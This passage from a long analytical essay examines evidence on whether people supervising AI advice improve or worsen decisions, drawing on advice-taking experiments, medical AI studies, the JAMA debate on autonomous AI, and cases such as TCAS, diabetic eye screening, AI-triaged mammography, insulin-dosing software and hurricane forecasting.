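Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people. In four of the datasets, doctors judged skin lesions or bowel growths. In the others, the participants were mostly laypeople, who tried to spot deepfake videos, false headlines or fake hotel reviews, judge whether a beer or book review was favourable, or predict which offenders police would arrest again. The machines were right 77 percent of the time on average, from 52 percent on headlines to 87 percent on hotel reviews.

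People and machines disagreed in about a third of cases. Only the machine was right in 21 of every 100 cases, and only the person was right in 13. People switched to the machine's answer in 34 percent of the cases where only the machine was right, and kept their own answer in 80 percent of the cases where only they were right.

Keeping a correct answer 80 percent of the time looks like good judgment, but people mostly kept their wrong answers too. They switched to the machine's answer 34 percent of the time when they should have and 20 percent of the time when they shouldn't, so they could tell good advice from bad only a little. (In four of the datasets, different people had answered with and without advice, so the researchers estimated these rates by comparing groups. The averages are rougher than they look.)

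Berger and colleagues separate two ways of using advice badly. You may be poor at telling which advice is right, or you may be too reluctant or too eager to take advice of any kind. They borrow signal detection theory, which measures the ability to discriminate as

*d′* = *z*(share of correct advice adopted) − *z*(share of wrong advice adopted)

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who adopted good and bad advice equally often would have a *d′* of 0. Someone who adopted 84 percent of the good advice and 16 percent of the bad would have a *d′* of about 2. Rates of 34 and 20 percent give about 0.43. The people who were worst at a task had the most to gain from the machine, but they were not consistently more willing to take its advice.

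Suppose a clinician diagnoses 70 of 100 moles correctly and a system diagnoses 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on about 56 moles, only the system on about 24, only the clinician on about 14, and neither on about 6. If she treats contrary advice as people in these experiments did, she will keep her answer on about 11 of the 14 moles that only she had right, but switch to the system's answer on only about 8 of the 24 that only it had right. She will then be right on about 75 moles, five more than she would be alone and five fewer than the system would be alone.

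She can't fix this by getting better at resisting bad advice. If she rejected every wrong answer but still adopted only 34 percent of the right ones, she would be right on 78 moles in 100, which is still below 80. With her ability to tell good advice from bad (a *d′* of 0.43), the best she could do would be to accept about 93 percent of the correct contrary advice and 85 percent of the wrong advice, which would make her right on about 80.4 moles in 100. She should therefore follow the system nearly every time, since sometimes refusing would gain her less than half a point. This supports limited preemption in practice, at least for someone who has only the photograph, though facts like the broken leg are still an exception.

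### Letting another person break the tie

Berger and colleagues propose a method, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to judge advice. A person and a machine each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the machine's answer either, settles it with an independent judgment. The table shows how the method would perform in the example if the second person is also right 70 percent of the time.

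| | Cases in 100 | Machine alone | Person with advice | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the machine right | 24 | 24 | 8.2 | 16.8 |
| Only the first person right | 14 | 0 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | | 80 | 75.4 | 82.6 |

The tie-breaker, who isn't defending an answer she has already given, does worse than an advised person when the machine is wrong, but much better in the larger number of cases where the machine is right.

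Across the ten datasets, the tie-break method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. It did better in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, though the smallest gain is negligible. In 16 comparisons covering another 50,390 decisions, the machine also gave some kind of explanation, such as highlighting the words in a review that had influenced it. The tie-break method was clearly more accurate in 11 of these, about equal in 2 and worse in 3. All three failures came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 percent of the time and so could add little as tie-breakers.

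Under this method, the machine's answer stands unless two people independently reject it. So the method beats the machine only if two people who agree are more reliable than the machine is. If each person is right with probability *h*, that requires the machine's accuracy to be below

*h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²)

For two people who are each right 70 percent of the time, the limit is about 84.5 percent. With a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, the tie-break method would score about 87 percent, which is worse than following the machine alone. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which two such people disagreeing with a 90 percent adviser were not enough to overturn its advice. If the people are each right 80 percent of the time, the limit rises to about 94 percent.

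Real people's mistakes also overlap with the machine's. When the machine was right and the first person was wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the machine 71 percent of the time. When the machine was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, probably because some cases mislead everybody. At those rates, in the 21 and 13 cases in 100, the two people overturned about six of the machine's correct answers and about six of its wrong ones. On these averages, the method did about as well as following the machine. It is still useful for a clinic that wants people involved in every decision, because it avoids the usual loss of accuracy.

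The method also needed another person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. When the machine was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people given the machine's advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone, so it is a poor choice if the machine's rare mistakes are the most dangerous ones. A hospital could reduce the expense of the extra person by having junior doctors answer first and senior ones break ties. In the data, compared with taking advice, the weakest performers gained 17 points when a strong performer broke their ties and lost about one point when a weak one did.

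These experiments only simulated this arrangement, by pairing answers that people had given alone. In a clinic, the tie-breaker would know that a colleague and a machine had disagreed, and the first doctor might take less care if she knew that software was also checking the mole.

### How general the pattern is

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, enough to move an average person to about the 74th percentile. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

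*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the result of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination was 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI did, the combination was 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Most of those experiments used older systems that made simple predictions. In October 2026, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second estimate is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments test the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the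 researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. It is somewhat reassuring that the findings agree with the 2024 result, which people produced by hand.

The better of the person and the machine is a demanding standard for comparison. To meet it by always using the better one, people would have to know in advance which that was. The comparison also takes whichever scored higher in the same experiment, which favours a lucky score. But where a machine has a long lead on a well-tested task, people do know which is better, so the comparison is fair.

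Medicine seems to follow the pattern. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses two studies covering six clinical settings and 8,723 readings, each a single clinician's judgment of a single case. In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone. For melanoma, AI support improved clinicians' results by about 8 points and left them only about 2 points behind the model, a gap that could just about be chance. Those 1,508 melanoma readings also appear to be among the data that Berger and colleagues used, so the two papers are not completely independent.

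Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reviewed 52 clinical studies and found that AI helped clinicians but that teams rarely got the full benefit of both. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Rajiva Gupta, a doctor, puts the improvement over unaided clinicians at seven points and says that fewer than half the teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they saw one after the other. That fits Berger's result, since people who haven't yet committed to an answer have less to give up.

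The evidence on language models is newer and less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with a model did not always beat the model alone. Documentation quality improved, but about 26 to 36 percent of the output still contained factual errors.

### Accepting too much

Despite the evidence that people are reluctant to take advice, psychologists have also spent decades documenting automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated aids. In an early experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put people in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it were more likely to miss events that it failed to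 mention than people who worked without it. Some also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments that they knew to be accurate.

Doctors can make the same mistake. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. The researchers showed them a grade that supposedly came from an AI, and in 12 of 40 cases they made that grade wrong on purpose. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggested grade was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

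The two bodies of research may differ mainly in when people saw the advice. In six of Berger's ten datasets, people had already judged the same cases without help, so taking the advice meant changing an answer. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggested grade while they were forming their opinion. The type of answer may also matter, because it is easier to drift between neighbouring suspicion grades than from "real" to "fake".

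Both problems arise because people don't discriminate well between good and bad advice. Showing the machine's answer earlier makes people accept more of both, and whether that helps depends on how often the machine is right. If the clinician in the example accepted every suggestion, she would match the system's 80 percent accuracy, but with a system that was right only 60 percent of the time, she would lose 10 points. Nicholson Price, a law professor, told Michigan Law that clinicians often miss AI errors partly because they don't have time to check, and partly because people learn to defer to a machine that does well for long enough.

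*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, found no clear difference between doctors who got an AI's opinion before giving their own and doctors who got it afterwards. They worked on diagnoses with a version of ChatGPT built for collaboration, which compared the doctor's view with its own and criticised both. Doctors who got the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, and those who got it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher. The gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

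### Judges who overrule a risk score

Courts are a good place to study overrides, because judges are experienced, have the defendant in front of them and often see a risk score that they are free to reject. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions. It is hard to tell whether an override was a mistake, because a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The three researchers therefore compared judges who received similar cases but released different shares of defendants.

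In one study, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking but uninformative events. This is close to Meehl's advice to override a formula only for decisive facts it doesn't include, such as a broken leg. It also suggests that a court could improve its decisions by identifying the judges who override well and letting only them do so, though the other judges might object.

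People sometimes override a risk score for reasons other than risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) examines judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. The scores changed sentences, but reoffending did not clearly fall, partly because judges remained lenient towards young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. The scores don't measure blame, so a judge who overrides one for this reason may make the better decision, even if a researcher who counts only reoffending would call it a mistake.

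### Whether people can learn when to trust

Most of these experiments last about an hour, but a clinician may use the same system for years. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses all 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and argues that its discouraging result came partly from experimental designs that paid too little attention to human learning. The criticism is fair, because people who never find out whether the machine was right can't be expected to work out when to trust it.

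People may be slow to learn how accurate an AI is, even when they have evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI, whose accuracy differed by task, to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule would recommend. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 70 to 80 percent, they raised it to about 75.

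Participants also partly carried their estimates of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points more accurate they thought it was at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 or 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Some carry-over is sensible, but here the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. Bell's scientist was in danger of making the same mistake.

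Designers can make the learning easier by having the machine report a useful level of confidence, since people are bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with several versions of an AI that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence indicated which answers were right. This was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. Each 0.1 increase in AUC raised the accuracy of person and AI together by about two points, relative to the better of the two alone.

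*AutoAnalysis* found that combinations also did better when people and AI split up the work, for instance by taking different parts of a task, though it cautions that such comparisons between studies don't establish causes. Still, a clinician who supplies the patient's history while the system reads the photograph plausibly adds more than one who reads the same photograph again.

### The argument that supervision makes care worse

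In August 2026, JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. They argue that by 2030 AI working alone will probably be able to outperform doctors, including doctors who use AI, in some and maybe many kinds of medical work. If so, having a doctor check the machine's output would harm patients. The authors limit the argument to cognitive tasks, which excludes surgery and childbirth. They also exclude radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

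Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the argument that language models already outperform doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. The systems cited include OpenAI's o3 and an early version of Microsoft's MAI-DxO. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 percent of the 302 cases they were given from that set. The most realistic example is a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. Those using the AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it.

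The argument that doctors would spoil an AI's results is based mainly on Vaccaro's 2024 meta-analysis and on research into algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75 percent of studies on the topic find this aversion, and it is strongest in experts. Proponents add that doctors may lose skill by relying on AI, and that chess programs playing alone have been better than any human-computer team since 2017. They also cite a result, reported in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), in which GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92 percent on diagnostic reasoning while physicians using it reached 76 percent.

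Emanuel explained the reasoning in a trade magazine interview, as reported in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). He argued that if an AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, doctors who correct it will mostly introduce errors. He is right about the arithmetic, since a doctor who overrules such a system in 10 cases out of 1,000 can expect to fix at most one mistake and create at least nine.

The example leaves out how serious the mistakes are. If the one mistake the doctor caught would have killed somebody, and the nine unnecessary overrides each led only to an extra blood test, the doctor has done well. Nobody has shown 99.9 percent accuracy at diagnosing difficult cases, either. Even the Microsoft system got about 17 percent of the hard journal cases wrong.

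The evidence about teams is also narrower than the conclusion, because nearly all of it concerns people who see a machine's advice and then give the final answer. In Berger's data, advised people did worse than the machines on average, but the tie-break method, which also keeps people in control, did not. A hospital could also let the system decide and have doctors check a sample of its decisions, or let them intervene only for a listed set of reasons. So the experiments don't show that every form of supervision makes care worse. They do count against the common form in which a doctor sees the advice and then decides, and a hospital that keeps it needs a better reason than accuracy.

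The paper is also inconsistent about old evidence. According to epocrates, it dismisses a meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI, on the ground that 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But the 2024 meta-analysis it relies on stops in June 2023, and most of the systems in it weren't language models. The October 2026 update found the same pattern with newer systems, so the paper's position on this point was probably right, although the reason given for it was weak.

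The authors' commercial interests were bound to attract attention. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which treats patients online using AI, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm with healthcare investments. Doctors currently supervise Curai's AI, and the company would presumably save money if the rules no longer required this. These interests don't change the results of the studies, which mostly come from other people, but they are a reason to check which studies the authors left out. The oncologist Vinay Prasad noted that doctors had reacted fiercely online, and was surprised that anyone would call the central claim impossible.

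### The replies

The American Medical Association (AMA) responded within days. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that physicians have to be in the loop and asked whether anyone would want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework under which doctors remain responsible for clinical judgment, human connection and the proper use of technology.

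Whyte's question about chest pain is about what patients want. They may well want something other than the most accurate care available, and they have a right to. His point about tests, like the earlier example of Marcus and Tomás, is that a diagnosis doesn't settle what to do. But the JAMA article also covers treatment and chronic disease, and models did better than doctors on the management cases researchers have tested. The AMA represents doctors, so, like the Khoslas, it has an interest in the outcome.

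Whyte's criticisms of the evidence are stronger. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, an Italian news report, he objected that many of the studies were simulations without blinding and that not all of them support the thesis. He also pointed to research published in *Nature* in February 2026 that found most patients can't communicate well enough with language models to benefit from the models' knowledge. If that is right, a doctor might be valuable for giving the model the facts, even if she shouldn't overrule its answer. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT had existed for less than four years and that the prediction was about the next four.

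Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Most of the studies in the JAMA article measure the processes of healthcare, such as ordering the right test, rather than its outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. People who work on healthcare quality have learned over decades that better scores on processes often don't lead to better outcomes. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, where better treatment plans on paper didn't clearly lead to fewer treatment failures.

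*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured what happened to patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly complained that the claim of superiority "remains unproven". Emanuel accepts that the evidence from real clinics is thin, but says this is because hospitals can hardly run the trials without rules on liability and payment.

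But the Kenyan trial is weak evidence against the JAMA article in particular, because no group of patients got the model's plan unaltered. The clinical officers may have ignored advice that would have helped, as Emanuel and his co-authors would predict, or the advice may have made no difference to patients who were going to recover anyway. Separating these explanations would require a trial with a third group in which the model decides, which is hard to get past an ethics committee without better evidence that it's safe. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a Khosla Ventures essay that Vinod Khosla co-wrote, calls for such experiments.

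### Robert Wachter and the doormen

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, helped start the dispute. According to TecnoAndroid, he sent Emanuel his book *A Giant Leap*, which describes a future in which the best medicine still comes from doctors and algorithms working together, but most patients get only the algorithms. Emanuel had spent years telling Vinod Khosla that doctors' work was too complex for AI. The book made him wonder what would be left for doctors to do, and he asked Khosla to help him find out whether its premise was true.

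Journalists have cited Wachter as a critic of the article, but he agrees with part of it. He thinks that combining doctors and machines works and that the human sometimes spoils the result. He disagrees about what follows for the profession, and calls the mistake the doorman fallacy. People expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but expensive apartment buildings still employ them because they also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Likewise, a doctor who no longer makes the diagnosis may still be the best person to tell a patient that he is dying, or to help him choose a treatment he can live with.

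The doorman analogy is a good argument that doctors won't disappear, and Emanuel himself expects medical training to put more weight on empathy. But it doesn't justify letting doctors overrule the machine's diagnoses, since nobody asks a doorman to hold the door when the motor works better. The buildings that kept their doormen were also those whose residents could pay for them, which lends some support to the worry in Wachter's own book about who will get only the machine.

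Wachter also raises a question about fairness to the doctor, which he credits to Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law expert. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he describes a doctor who has learned to trust a system because it was right the last 20 times. Then it makes a mistake, she misses it, and the patient sues her. In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon argues that having doctors supervise AI in this way moves responsibility for safety from the companies that build the systems to the doctors who use them, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe.

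His example is an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a thyroid scan harmless when the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, justify going without the biopsy and reassure the patient. If she overrides it and the AI was right, the patient comes to harm and a signed record shows that she ignored the warning. A doctor in that position has a reason to accept the output even when she is fairly sure it is wrong, and training in how to judge advice would not remove that reason.

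## Where machines already decide, and on what conditions

A doctor who dreads signing an override will tend to follow the system, although nobody decided that she should. In some fields, people have openly decided how much a machine's output counts. Airline pilots must follow a collision warning even when it conflicts with a human controller's instructions. American hurricane forecasters still make the final forecast, although a model has been more accurate than they have.

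### Collision avoidance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona hit a Boeing 757 cargo plane over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The crash killed 71 people, 69 of them on the airliner, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which picks up signals from nearby aircraft and works out whether one of them is on a collision course. If so, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

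The Boeing's crew heard "descend" and descended. The Tupolev's crew heard "climb", but at almost the same moment a Swiss air traffic controller, who could not see either advisory, told them to descend. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, published a transcript of the last minute with its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), in which one member of the Tupolev's crew says "He is guiding us down" and another says "It says 'climb'". According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the crew did not answer the controller until he repeated the order 14 seconds later, and then they obeyed him. About half a minute later, the two descending aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

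Following the controller was an understandable choice. He had a radar picture of the whole area, and separating aircraft was his job. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS Pilot's Guide described the system as a "back-up" to controllers. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the international rules were also ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

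The BFU rejected the idea that a crew should weigh the two instructions and follow the better one, partly because checking with the controller could use up the time left to get out of the way. It also argued that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it.

Suppose each crew follows its advisory nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite. The aircraft separate if both crews comply or if both do the opposite. They move in the same direction when exactly one crew complies, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent, of encounters. This would never happen if every crew complied, and it would happen in half of all encounters, the worst possible rate, if crews complied half the time. Even a pilot with excellent judgment therefore usually makes things worse by overriding the advisory, unless the other crew can predict what she will do. Each crew has a reason to comply because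 the other crew is complying.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its rules so that an advisory from the collision-avoidance system takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Pilots may refuse only if complying would endanger the aircraft, and they tell the controller afterwards. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that complying can mean breaking other binding rules, including the controller's altitude instructions. A pilot who breaks those rules to comply has still followed the procedure, so she is in a much better position than the endocrinologist who has to justify every disagreement in writing.

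Real near-collisions are too rare for a trial, so engineers test TCAS mainly on simulated encounters, and investigators study the real ones afterwards. The BFU, which investigated the Überlingen collision, criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, most harshly. Skyguide accepted that it had not been training controllers or managing safety properly. The BFU did not treat TCAS's part in the accident as a reason to give pilots more discretion.

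### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment prevents much of the harm, but many patients don't get their eyes examined while they still see well. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), software that tests for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

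Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) report the main evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten practices and had full results for 819. Specialists at a separate reading centre used better images to determine who had more than mild retinopathy. The system correctly identified 87.2 percent of the people who had it and 90.7 percent of those who didn't, beating the targets of 85 and 82.5 percent that the researchers had set in advance. It could produce a result for about 96 percent of patients.

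Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients tested have more than mild disease. At those rates, the system would refer 87 of them and miss 13, and would also refer about 84 people who don't have it. About half of the referrals would be false alarms, but a false alarm leads only to an eye examination that the patient should probably have had anyway. Missing the 13 patients is the more serious failure, because they go home for a year with a reassuring result.

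The system's main advantage is that patients can have their eyes examined at their diabetes clinic. An ophthalmologist may well be better at reading a retina, but that doesn't help patients who never see one. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested whether the system increases screening in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a trial with 164 young people. Everyone offered the AI examination at their clinic had their eyes checked, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way.

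Clinics have been slow to adopt these systems. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, counted about 15,000 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from 2018 to mid-2023, though tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should accept liability for its errors. That is sensible, since the nurse who takes the photograph cannot judge the result.

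### Deciding how many people read a mammogram

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening in which AI scored each scan for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the scans at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk, and the software also helped the radiologists read the scans. The AI therefore decided how many radiologists read each scan, but not whether a woman had cancer.

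*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of scans had a single reader. That is 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a 45 percent cut, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction of 44.2 percent. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, with no significant rise in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller gap in cancer detection, which just missed statistical significance.

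Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that the system missed fewer. To check that, the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12 percent reduction, which is too strong because the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly did so.

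Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was also higher in the AI group, at 80.5 percent (338 of 420) compared with 73.8 percent (262 of 355). Screening in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the other 65 may have been cancers that would have appeared later, in which case finding them early was probably good for the women. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these cases, and both raise sensitivity.

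If the software gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, one radiologist still has a chance to see it, though the low score might make her look less carefully. She may not be there mainly for accuracy, since AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study. Having a radiologist read every scan does give each woman a doctor who is answerable for the reading. Some American clinics, Hungary and the Danish capital region already use AI in screening, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

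### Insulin doses within a clinician's limits

People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin usually begin with a low dose and raise it in steps until their blood sugar is in range. Someone has to check the readings before each increase, and a busy clinic may not do it until the next appointment. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that adjusts the dose at home.

In the insulin-dosing app that FDA (2025) describes, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for changing the dose. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by typing or by talking to an AI agent. A deterministic algorithm, not the AI agent, calculates the dose, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The app has no more knowledge of insulin than the clinician whose rule it applies. Its advantage is that it can check the readings every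 few days.

The app can't change the dose by more than 20 percent at a time unless the clinician specifies otherwise. It can raise the dose every three to ten days, depending on the insulin. It can lower the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. Four 20 percent increases in a row would slightly more than double the dose, in under two weeks on the fastest schedule, so the maximum dose is the more important limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

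The company did no clinical testing for this clearance. The FDA accepted that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator, on the basis of software, cybersecurity and usability tests. That is easier to defend for a program that carries out a doctor's instructions than for one that makes a diagnosis. The best evidence that the general approach helps patients is still Nayak, Vakili and colleagues' *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), the insulin trial that Emanuel and his co-authors cited. Patients with the voice assistant took 83 percent of their insulin as instructed, compared with 50 percent for the others. But the trial had only 32 patients, and DHInsights reports that UpDoc was founded afterward, so its app is a later product than the one tested.

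The FDA also approved a plan for future changes. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists what the company may alter without applying again, including the default blood sugar range and the maximum dose that a clinician can set. Each change must pass every automated test and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged, and the company must notify users. These conditions deal fairly well with the worry that a vendor could replace a tested product overnight, but the defaults may still change after a clinician has accepted them.

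A similar product from Dexcom, which the FDA cleared in November 2025, is used only until the patient's blood sugar stays in range (Pharmacy Times, 2025). For UpDoc, the prescribing clinician is responsible for the plan and the company for the software, including reports of harm to patients. It is less clear who is responsible when a patient misreports a reading to the agent and gets the wrong dose.

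### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast of each storm's position and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season it scores every forecast against what the storm did. This is the most thorough record of the five, and Google DeepMind's model looks very good on it.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the center's own scoring of the 2025 season, found that DeepMind's model forecast storm tracks (where a storm will go) slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and better from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The lead grew in 2026. Through 6 September, the model's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30 percent at five days, according to meteorologist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away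 the competition* (2026). In early October, conventional models initially had Hurricane Isaias heading for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the Florida Panhandle (KJZZ, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

The center's forecasters treat the model as one source among several and don't hand the track forecast over to it. Dan Brown, who runs the center's forecasting operations, told AFP that in 2026 it had added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models. He also said, in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a city need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives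 up some accuracy to avoid such swings.

When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors of any source, including the official forecast, but its predictions jumped around before settling. James Franklin, who used to head a branch of the National Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had converged on the right track faster and more steadily.

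The model's advantage is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It has roughly matched the official forecasts of storm strength but not beaten them by much. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that strength depends on small-scale detail, and that direct observations are sparse over the open ocean, where much of a hurricane's development happens. This matters because storms can strengthen dangerously fast. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo went from a tropical storm to the highest category in 24 hours. The center's forecasters caught more of the storms that strengthened this quickly between 2023 and 2025 than the models they had available at the time.

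The center is accountable when its forecasts are wrong. It is a public agency with published targets, and in its report for 2025 it acknowledged that its two-day Atlantic track forecasts were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, against a goal of 52.

### Comparing the five

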